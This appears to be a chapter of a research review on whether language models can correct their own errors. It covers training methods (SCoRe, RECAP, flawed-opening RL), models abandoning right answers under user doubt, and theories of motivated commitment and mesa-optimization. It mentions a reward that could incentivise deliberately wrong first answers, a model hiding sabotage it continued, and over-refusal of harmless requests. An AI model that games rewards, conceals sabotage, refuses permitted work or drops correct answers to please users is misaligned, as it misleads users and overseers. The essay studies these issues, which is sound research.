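Asking a model for the best case against its answer doesn't imply that the answer is wrong. Telling the model that its answer is wrong is a claim, and its usefulness depends on who makes it and when. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 two-option questions right. If a user calls every answer wrong and the model switches each time, it ends with 10 right. If the user objects only to the 10 wrong answers, it ends with 100 right. Sending the objection only after errors, as in the mathematics test above, therefore gives the model information from the answer key.

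In practice, a model may take even a neutral request as a hint that its answer is wrong, as Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment suggested. Huang and colleagues also found that neutral wording could lower accuracy. When they told GPT-4-Turbo that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and asked it to report serious problems, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 84.0% to 81.5%. When they asked it to decide whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems, accuracy fell to 74.5%. For Llama-2, the same two requests lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 37.5% and 26.0%, respectively.

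A model told to argue against a correct answer will usually produce an argument. Whether it then abandons the answer depends on how it evaluates that argument, and without new information it can only use what it already knew. Asking for the best case for each option before the model chooses would at least make the request less one-sided.

Zhang, Han and colleagues' *VeriHarness* has the model check the argument against source files. One of its two investigators, the consensus challenger, takes claims that all ten attempts agree on, proposes ways each could be false, and tests those possibilities against the files. In a worked example, all the attempts give a company's revenue in dollars, and the challenger finds from the source that the figure is in euros. The other investigator uses the same kind of evidence to settle disagreements between attempts. Because the files come from outside the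 model, this is correction with external feedback, even though the same model does the checking.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score over the five sets of tasks rose from 49.6 for a single attempt to 52.6 with the challenger alone and 56.1 with both investigators. A version of the model that could read the same files and revise the work, but didn't have the investigators' instructions, scored 53.1. Apart from the single attempt, all of these methods start from ten attempts at each task, so they use far more computation than asking for one counterargument.

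On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all the attempts had got right. Zhang, Han and colleagues found that it was much less reliable at finding errors that all the attempts shared. In about 70% of the ones it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. The model tended to stop checking where its earlier attempts had stopped. It did better with a list of specific common mistakes, such as a growth rate calculated over different years from those in its label.

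## Training models to recover from their own errors

Developers can also train a model to correct its mistakes, whereas restarts and prompts for counterarguments leave the model unchanged. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, here wrong answers followed by corrections. The results so far conflict. Training on Tsui's 5,306 correction traces greatly reduced one model's blind spot for planted errors, but training on Kang and colleagues' examples of corrected mistakes barely changed how often two models repaired wrong answers.

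### Why imitating corrections can fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to imitate examples of corrected answers to competition mathematics problems. The model answered each problem and then revised its answer, without being told whether the first one was right. One training set contained only revisions from wrong to right. Another paired each wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also made a larger version of each set by adding examples in which both answers were right.

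The table gives results on 500 new problems, as percentages of all problems. The last row is the team's own method, SCoRe.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions + right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matched answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
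| Matched answers + right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After training on successful revisions alone, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before. Every example contained a mistake, so the model could not learn when to leave an answer alone. When pairs of two right answers were added to a dataset that matched wrong answers with right ones, the trained model's second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for cases where a model learns to give the best first answer it can and then makes superficial changes or none.

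The other problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the model makes after training. In the café sum, a model might learn from examples to repair 72 − 15 = 67. If training also makes that slip rare, the model's remaining errors may be misreadings, such as counting the broken cups as sold, which the examples never covered. The researchers saw a similar mismatch during training on matched answers. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new first answers.

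Reinforcement learning on new attempts removes this mismatch because the model always trains on its current errors, but it didn't prevent the collapse. When the team simply rewarded correct second answers, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn that reward either by correcting its first answer or by getting the problem right the first time and repeating the answer.

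### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) discourages the model from repeating its first answer. The first stage of training rewards only the second answer and uses a penalty to keep first answers close to those of the original model, so the model has to learn to do something different in its second attempt.

In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the model receives a bonus for improving between them. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, is

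reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, two right answers score 2 points, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3, two wrong answers score 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. Since correcting a wrong answer scores more than giving two right ones, the formula could in principle train a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, where the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

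With SCoRe, the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe had fewer wrong answers left to correct, however, and the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to 2.3%. At 60% accuracy, a second attempt breaks even when the first share is 1.5 times the second, and here it was about six times.

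The original model's second answers are a weak baseline because reviewing made them much worse than its first answers. A model that the team trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems out of 500, but the model had to write two solutions. SCoRe's final accuracy fell by 3 points without the first stage and by 1.8 points without the bonus.

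Majority voting also worked better when some of the solutions were revisions. With 32 solutions per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent and by 10.5 points when half were revisions.

For code, the team trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With SCoRe, the model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% for the original model. The improvement here came more from fixing wrong answers than from preserving right ones. The share of problems that went from wrong to right nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

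The code experiment also shows why testing a model on another model's mistakes can give a misleading picture of how well it corrects its own. The model trained on matched answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, close to the 60.6% repaired by the model trained with SCoRe. But when it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

### Imitation that starts from the model's own failures

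Imitation may work better if each training example starts from one of the model's own failed attempts. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut failed attempts off halfway and had the same model continue each one five times. They trained the model to imitate only the continuations that reached the right answer, so that it didn't learn to reproduce the first half of the failed attempt.

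Error-recovery training raised the AIME 2025 score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the same number of solutions that had succeeded from the start raised it to 34.7%. Error-recovery training also did better on the other tests, usually by one or two points. The 2.8-point gap on AIME is small for a 30-problem test, especially since the result was unstable. Increasing the basic training set from 8,000 to 10,000 examples lowered the score from 40.0% to 33.3%, although adding examples from a second round of failures avoided the drop.

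Chen and colleagues cite phrase counts as evidence of self-correction. The model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024, while the model trained on successful solutions wrote it 60 times. The count doesn't show how often the model had actually been wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from flawed openings

Several newer methods start a model off with incorrect reasoning and reward it for reaching the right final answer. The reward is the same whether the model corrects that reasoning or abandons it and starts again.

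In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write first steps of solutions, each containing one mistake. The mistake was either a calculation error, such as a lost minus sign, or a reasoning error, such as a misapplied rule. They then trained Qwen3-4B to continue from these steps, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

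After training on both kinds of error, the model solved 41% of ordinary problems, up from 31%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without flawed openings, gave the same 41%. When problems began with a flawed opening, the model trained on such openings solved 24%, compared with 19% after ordinary training and 20% before training. The advantage over ordinary training is five problems out of 100, and Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars overlap too much for strong conclusions. If the ordinary and flawed sets are equally hard, the untrained model kept a larger share of its usual accuracy (about 65%) than the model trained on flawed openings (59%).

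In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a model's own rare failures to try to get more training out of problems it nearly always solves. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and makes 16 attempts per training group, all the attempts will be correct in about 44% of groups. In those groups, every attempt earns the same reward and so has an advantage of zero, which means the model learns nothing from them.

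The team had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each of 7,500 problems 128 times, and found 2,147 problems that it failed between one and seven times. For each of these, they took one failed attempt and cut it off at the point where the model's chance of recovering was closest to 50%. Training then started from these partial attempts and rewarded only a correct final answer.

Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the openings raised it only to 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new, harder problems raised it to 44.0%. The model trained with the openings also recovered better from errors. When it continued from the first 30% of a failed attempt, its accuracy fell 6.5 points below its usual level, compared with 12.0 points for the original model and 16.9 for the model trained on harder problems. The model trained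 on harder problems was about as accurate overall as the one trained with the openings, so general ability can't explain the difference in recovery.

A model's recorded failures go out of date as it improves. After progress stopped, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the trained model and continued training, which raised average accuracy slightly further, to 45.0%.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got better results with another model's errors. They trained Qwen3-4B to continue from the openings of a weaker model's failed attempts, lengthening the openings when recovery became too easy and shortening them when it was too hard. The model averaged 42.2% on five reasoning tests, compared with 39.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on openings from its own earlier failures, collected before training, gave 40.7%. Those openings did the most harm at first,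 but the model soon learned to handle them, while the weaker model's errors stayed difficult for longer. The method also raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms of a text-based household game to 88.1%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training.

### Unsafe and overcautious openings

RECAP, a method from 2025, applies the same idea to safety. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Some requests came with the opening of a reasoning trace written by another model, which leaned towards helping if the request was harmful and towards refusing if it was harmless. The reward depended on the final response, so a model that followed the opening received little reward.

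The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Safe, no opening | Safe, unsafe opening | Helpful on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 96.0 |
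| Qwen-14B, ordinary | 99.0 | 80.5 | 96.8 |
| RECAP, Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

RECAP improved most over ordinary training in recovering from unsafe openings. Ordinary training also made the Llama model, but not the Qwen model, refuse many more harmless requests on this test. RECAP avoided this increase. Mathematical accuracy held up or rose slightly in both models, although none of the mathematics problems came with an opening.

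Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the Qwen model's traces for self-reflection, such as revising a claim or recognising that a statement was unsafe. When the traces began with planted unsafe openings, 83.4% contained self-reflection after RECAP and 59.7% after ordinary training. On a harder set of harmful requests with no planted openings, the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%.

### Detecting errors or distrusting openings

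A model could pass many of these tests without detecting an error if training had only taught it to rely less on all openings. Testing it with correct openings helps distinguish this from error detection. If a model ignores a share g of all openings and solves those problems from the question, the harm from wrong openings and the help from correct ones should both shrink by the proportion g. A model that detects errors should lose less from wrong openings and still benefit fully from correct ones.

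Kim and colleagues ran this comparison on 131 problems that each of their models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the third row, the team cut every failed attempt halfway through, without measuring how often the model recovered.

| Model | No opening | 30% of a wrong attempt | 30% of a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
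| Trained, cut where recovery was near 50% | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Trained, cut halfway | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

For the second-row model, the harm shrank by 46% and the help by 40%, roughly as expected if the model trusted all openings less. For the third-row model, the harm shrank by 73% and the help by 39%, which suggests some ability to tell good openings from bad. With 131 problems and one wrong opening for each, the difference between these two models could easily be due to chance. Each model also continued its own attempts, so training may have made the openings more alike in quality without changing how the model treats them. Giving every model the same openings would rule out this explanation.

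A model that distrusts openings in general does worse when the opening is correct. On these figures, the training behind the second row helps overall only if more than about 36% of openings are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning on wrong drafts similarly made GPT-OSS-20B much worse at using correct drafts.

One of Xu and colleagues' controls also suggests that the model learns to distrust the openings it is given. Training on openings made of random tokens raised the average score from 39.6% to 40.5%, about a third of the gain from training on the weaker model's errors. Random tokens contain no mathematical mistake to find, so that part of the gain, if it isn't chance, may come from learning to start again. Training on correct openings lowered the score to 36.6%, perhaps because the model learned to rely on them.

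RECAP's planted openings always point toward the wrong response, so a model could take a different shortcut and earn the reward by doing the opposite of whatever the opening suggests. The models must have learned more than this, because they also improved on requests without planted openings. But when the researchers planted openings only in harmful requests, increasing the share of those requests with openings made the model less helpful on harmless ones. When every harmful request had an unsafe opening, the model was also less safe than with a moderate share. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model depended on the flawed openings and had not learned to begin safe reasoning itself. Giving a RECAP-trained model a sound opening, such as a helpful start on a harmless request, would test whether it reverses good reasoning too.

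Another test is whether models can recover from kinds of error they did not see in training. RECAP's models handled unsafe openings from a different model than the one used in training, but the kind of mistake was the same. Amjith and colleagues came closer by training separate models on calculation errors and reasoning errors. These models solved 21% and 23% of problems with flawed openings, respectively, but the test set mixed both kinds of error. Scoring each model only on the kind it had not seen would show whether the skill transfers.

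SCoRe provides the best evidence that training can help a model correct its own errors. In mathematics, the trained model corrected 29 of its wrong first answers and spoiled only 7 right ones. If it had solved each problem again with the same ability, it would, on average, have spoiled as many answers as it corrected. But the model may not have detected its errors. The first stage of training improved second answers while keeping first answers from improving, so the model may simply solve problems better on its second turn. Hiding the first answer during that turn would test this. If accuracy stayed at 64.4%, the model would not have needed to find its errors to correct them.

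## Inability, trained habit or commitment to a conclusion

If a model corrects more of its wrong answers after training, it must have left some uncorrected before, but the improvement doesn't show why. There are four main explanations, and more than one can apply to the same model. Suppose a model working on the café sum has written 72 − 15 = 67 and goes on to get £134.

- Capability limit: the model can't tell that 67 is wrong, or can't work out the right value.
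- Activation failure: it can do both, but training never gave it the habit of doing so in the middle of its own turn.
- Reasonable inference: the model treats 67 as evidence, because figures in a line of working are usually right.
- Motivated commitment: something in the model works to preserve 67 because the model has already reached it.

A reasonable inference can still be wrong. In the prize-or-frog game, the model relies on its own guess as if an expert had made it. This is a mistake about where the text came from, and the model would make it whether or not it was committed to the answer.

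### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can change who the prompt names as the author of a wrong answer, whether the model can see the answer, whether the word "Wait" follows it, and the penalty for keeping it. The table shows what should happen under each explanation.

| Explanation | Error relabelled as someone else's | Answer hidden | "Wait" added | Keeping the answer becomes costly |
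|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No change | Similar mistakes | No change | No change |
| Activation failure | More corrections | Mostly right answers | Many more corrections | No change, unless the warning prompts a check |
| Reasonable inference | Trust depends on how reliable the named author is | The pull disappears | More doubt, since people who write "Wait" often reconsider | More checking, and doubtful answers dropped |
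| Motivated commitment | Weaker defence of the answer | The pull disappears | Brief doubt, then a return to the answer | The model pays to keep the answer, up to a point |
| Tested? | Yes, on planted errors and first choices | Yes, on first choices | Yes, on planted errors | Indirectly, in role-played investments |

Relabelling and hiding can show that a model has the ability to correct an error, but they do little to separate the other three explanations. Adding "Wait" is more informative, because that one word removed most of the blind spot in models without reasoning training, which fits activation failure much better than commitment. Tsui also found that words such as "Wait" and "However" were 179.5% more common in the models' replies on GSM8K, and 73.6% more common on PRM800K, when the error was in the user's message than when it was in the model's own turn. But the predictions about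 "Wait" give only the direction of its effect. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* lists the lack of a quantitative condition for when such a word will work as one of the gaps in earlier theory.

A test of cost would need careful design, because a confident reasoner should also be willing to pay to keep an answer. Suppose a model earns 10 points for a right final answer to a two-option question, but pays k points if it keeps its first choice. If it gives that choice a probability p of being right, keeping it is worth 10p − k and switching is worth 10(1 − p). It should keep its choice only if

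p > 1/2 + k/20

If a model loses 4 points for keeping its first answer, it should keep that answer only when it considers it more than 70% likely to be right. A model that keeps an answer it considers 60% likely to be right gives up more points than it can expect to gain. It might have misunderstood the scoring, so the experimenter would also need to present the same first choices as another model's. If the model gives up more points to keep its own choices, misunderstanding the rules can't be the whole explanation.

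Increasing the penalty for keeping an answer could then help separate a habit from a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, draw on the distinction in psychology between habits, which are fairly insensitive to the value of an outcome, and goal-directed actions, which are chosen for their outcomes. A model with a habit of repeating itself would keep its answer however large the penalty, while a model with a goal of preserving the answer, among other goals, should give it up once the penalty is large enough. The role-played investments are only a rough substitute for this test, but o4-mini did move money away from a failing division it had chosen itself.

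### An argument for commitment

If a colleague defends a forecast by questioning the data, then the method, and finally the motives of whoever objected, people conclude that he wants to keep the forecast. The case for motivated commitment in language models has the same form:

1. Models keep conclusions that they can recognise as wrong.
2. Inability, the role format and ordinary inference don't explain this.
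3. Models protect these conclusions by different means as circumstances change.
4. Therefore, something in them works like a goal of preserving the conclusion.

There is good evidence that models can recognise some of the errors they fail to correct. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its own false justifications in a new session, it rejected 87% of them. The small models that Tsui tested caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors when a user presented them. These low figures may reflect how little the small models knew rather than the type of error, because GPT-4's false justifications were also natural errors and GPT-4 was then a leading model.

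A model that can spot an error in a separate session may still have missed it while writing, just as people miss misspellings in their own letters that they would spot in a friend's. The failure to correct the error supports commitment only if the model registered the error while writing, and a separate session can't show that. Low effort can also produce the same behaviour when there is no conclusion to protect. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could only measure imprecisely. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

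Researchers can check a model's internal activations for signs that it settled on an answer early. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies cases where the prompt hints at an answer and the model argues for it without mentioning the hint. The paper suggests that the model may commit to the hinted answer first and then write a justification. To test this, it trains probes, small classifiers that read the activations, to predict such reasoning before the model has written any of it. Accurate predictions would show that the prompt had largely determined the outcome. They wouldn't show a drive to defend the answer, because a model that simply treated the hint as good evidence would be just as predictable. The hinted answer also comes from the prompt rather than from the model's own reasoning.

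### What inability, format and inference leave unexplained

The latitude experiment is the best evidence that these three explanations are incomplete. Gemma 3 favoured its earlier answer when the prompt labelled that answer as Gemma's, but not when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model. Inability and format can't explain the difference, and ordinary inference would give more weight to the other model's answer.

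The argument's second premise still has a gap, because it leaves out the habit of standing by one's own statements, which a model could learn from human conversations. A defender could fairly reply that this habit is itself a disposition to preserve conclusions, but then saying that a model is committed to a conclusion is almost as weak a claim as saying that it has a habit. The difference then depends on whether the model changes methods when one stops working.

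The experiment that comes closest to showing a motive is about opinions rather than errors. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if they believe they chose to write it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one's actions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, and then rated him on four questions. In some runs the model was told which essay to write, while in others it was told that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Before giving the ratings, it was asked to disregard the essay and use its broad knowledge.

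Across 900 runs, the average ratings after positive and negative essays were 1.76 standard deviations apart when the prompt ordered the essay and 2.32 apart when it offered a choice, so about three quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the effect may occur because later text tends to match the tone of earlier text. They attribute the increase under free choice to something that works like human self-consistency. Better essays didn't seem to explain the increase, which remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of essay quality.

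Ordinary inference could also explain the effect of choice. Suppose half of all writers admire a leader. When free to choose, admirers praise him nine times in ten and critics once in ten. Freely chosen praise then raises the probability that its writer is an admirer from 50% to 90%. Praise written to order leaves it at 50%, because admirers and critics would both comply. A model that predicts how the essay's writer would rate the leader will therefore give more extreme ratings after a free choice, even if it has no drive for consistency.

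Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, without any discomfort to relieve. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) implements dissonance, self-perception and a third theory, self-consistency, as separate decision procedures for simulated agents. A minimal agent with none of these procedures didn't change its attitude in any condition, so the shift isn't automatic in every system of this kind. The three theories overlap in the behaviour they predict, so a shift alone isn't enough to identify which procedure produced it.

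Critics of the GPT-4o experiment reject the comparison with dissonance. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* reports that an essay's slant affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say their new data invalidate this evidence, and point out that they never claimed the model was sentient. The critics' result fits the large effect found when GPT-4o had no choice. That result alone doesn't explain why offering a choice made the effect larger, but the inference about the writer could explain it.

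### Whether the defence adapts

The claim that a model blocked from defending a conclusion in one way will find another has the weakest support. Models have protected wrong conclusions in several ways. GPT-4 invented a factorisation, some models approved faulty working when asked to check it, and Mythos 5 often hid the sabotage it continued. But these were different models in different experiments, so they can't show that a single model switches methods when blocked.

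Many results suggest that models do not protect their answers, since a model that did should discount criticism, or at least look harder for reasons to distrust the critic. In the FlipFlop experiment, an expression of doubt was often enough to make a model drop its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 overreacted to contrary advice even when it could see its own first answer. After they allowed for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer, the advice still moved its confidence twice as far as Bayes' rule warranted. The adviser's stated accuracy also affected Gemma 3's decisions about as much when the answer was visible as when it was hidden.

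The best reply is that a model can be weakly committed to a conclusion and still give it up out of deference to people. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. If so, commitment should be easiest to see when nobody objects, and models reasoning on their own did show belief entrenchment in the martingale test. However, the test measured only the direction in which beliefs moved, and a belief can drift steadily in one direction without the model adapting its methods to keep it moving that way.

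A more direct test would take one model and one wrong answer, and rule out the model's ways of defending that answer one at a time. The model might first approve £134 using a rough estimate, so the experimenter would require an exact recalculation and then supply a calculator's output. If the model approved the answer only when it could use a vague check, a habit would explain its behaviour. If it produced a new justification at every stage, including justifications that were rare in its training data, the case that it had a goal of defending the answer would be much stronger.

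### A goal without a search

Passing that test would not by itself show that the network contains a planner that works out how to keep its answer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for this idea. An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good network weights. If it produces a network that also runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

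Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to do so. They separately define a system's behavioural objective as whatever its behaviour appears to pursue. Every system has one, though a bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap.

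A language model could preserve a conclusion over a long trace in the same way, through a small tendency that operates in every forward pass. Suppose a trace has 40 points at which the model might turn against its answer. If the chance of turning is 5% at each point, the answer survives the whole trace with probability

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If training has made phrases that fit the existing text slightly more probable, and the model has only a 1% chance of turning away from its answer at each of 40 points, it keeps that answer in 0.99⁴⁰, or about two thirds, of traces instead of one in eight. This can happen even though no forward pass has compared whole traces or planned an ending.

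The same tendency can look inventive because the continuation that fits the earlier answer depends on the context. After an objection it is a rebuttal, and when a check is requested it is a check that confirms the answer. In both cases, the network only has to favour text that agrees with what is already there.

A planner might be better at preserving an answer when it has to move away from that answer first. For example, it could concede a minor error to gain the reader's trust and then return to £134. A tendency that only favoured agreement with the answer at each step would make such a concession less likely. Even a concession like this wouldn't prove that the model had searched for a way to keep its answer, because people often concede small points in an argument and the model could have learned the pattern from them. In principle, a large enough table of stored responses could reproduce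 any finite set of outputs from a search, so distinguishing a search from a learned pattern requires evidence about the computation inside the network.

Commitment and mesa-optimization also don't have to occur together. A model could have a fixed disposition to defend its conclusions without searching for anything. Or it could search for correct answers but keep a wrong one because it searched poorly. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

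### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model's abilities would allow a 17 cm tower, and it builds a 16.5 cm tower, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. To estimate what the model would achieve by fully using its abilities, the researchers test each part of the task separately, then simulate a model that performs each part as well in the full task as the real model did in the separate tests. Measuring poorly therefore doesn't lower the model's score if it makes the best use of the measurements it has.

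The team tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short, usually because they stopped measuring too soon. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap between its performance and its ability. All the tested models are now old. The team left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

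The scores concern only the goal given in the prompt, so they don't directly measure a goal of preserving conclusions, but the method could be adapted to do so. Suppose a model ends at £134 in 3% of fresh attempts, in 40% of ordinary attempts with that answer in view, and in 90% when told to defend it. If fresh attempts replace random choices as the baseline, the score is (40 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 0.43. Copying would raise this score just as a goal would, so the experimenter would also have to check whether the score fell when copying was impossible.

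Persistence is equally hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues had a tower fall down partway through the task and recorded whether models rebuilt it. They also counted how many measurements models took when each added less than the last, but noted that weaker models sometimes complicated the count by getting stuck in a loop of repeated actions. A model that keeps returning to £134 may be in a similar loop.

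In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B cross small grids to reach a goal square, with the whole grid in view. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt didn't always suppress the association. This would explain the behaviour without assuming that the model wanted keys. Defending an earlier answer could likewise come from an association between having said something and supporting it.

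The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations. The reconstruction was imprecise, but 82.5% of the model's moves were efficient on it. Of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were efficient on the reconstructed one. Some would match by chance, but many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate representation of where things were. A probe for errors could similarly show whether the model represents the wrong answer 67 as correct, in which case it would not be sticking to an answer it represents as wrong.

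Before the model reasoned, other probes predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They predicted all five of the next moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, still far above chance. So the network held some information about its route, but information that a probe can read may play no part in the decision. When the team tested this by editing the activations, single-layer edits at the probed positions had no effect. Moves changed only when the team edited all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. It would be just as hard to show that a "preserve this conclusion" signal found with a probe caused anything.

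### What training rewards

Pretraining favours consistent text. Most people who publish an argument settle on the conclusion before they write the final version, and few leave in the mistakes they made on the way. If a document contains a wrong number, the next line usually builds on it. A network that predicts such documents well will learn to continue from what is already written, which is enough to produce a habit of consistency without a goal. The same habit helps a model continue correct work.

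Rewarding correct final answers encourages useful revision, but sometimes only weakly. Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent that learned to go to red things would earn as much reward as one that learned to go to doors, and the difference would show only when the doors were blue. Keeping the first answer could be a similar shortcut. If first answers are right 95% of the time, a model that always keeps them scores 95%, while one that corrects a fifth of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones scores only 96%. On harder problems, where first answers are right 40% of the time, the scores are 40% and 52%.

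The training method used for DeepSeek-R1 gives the shortcut less of an advantage than these figures imply. The model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong replies, where a corrected answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one the model has kept. This training therefore discourages a general goal of preserving conclusions, at least on problems with an answer key.

Some persistence is still useful. Kumaran and colleagues cite perception research in which people judged the direction of moving dots and then estimated it more exactly. The estimates leaned towards the category people had already chosen. In one model of this behaviour, people treat their first choice as settled, which makes them less accurate but spares them from tracking every alternative. A language model with a limited number of tokens may also do better if it doesn't reconsider every step. It would keep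 steps that are probably right, but a few wrong ones would remain too.

### Whether self-correction is innate

Another view is that models don't really have an ability to correct themselves, so training or habit can't be suppressing one. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view for stereotypes and toxic language. They studied three small models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one test, each question mentioned social groups but gave too little information to answer, so the right response was always that the answer is unknown.

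Liu and colleagues found that self-correction prompts telling Mistral-7B to avoid stereotypes raised its accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%, and to 99.3% when it also reasoned step by step. They then asked it to name the group that a question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined, it did this worse with the self-correction text in its context than without it. In another test, the model made its responses less toxic more often than it correctly identified the less toxic of two of its own responses. The researchers conclude that the models improve their answers without recognising what was wrong with them, probably by using shallow associations.

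The stereotype result is plausible, because a model could score perfectly by answering "unknown" every time. The toxicity result is weaker evidence, because Mistral-7B's responses had low toxicity scores even before correction, so many of the pairs may have differed too little for a fair test. The prompts also stated what a good answer should avoid, whereas a model asked to review a sum isn't told where the mistake is. The findings therefore don't show that models are unable to correct reasoning errors.

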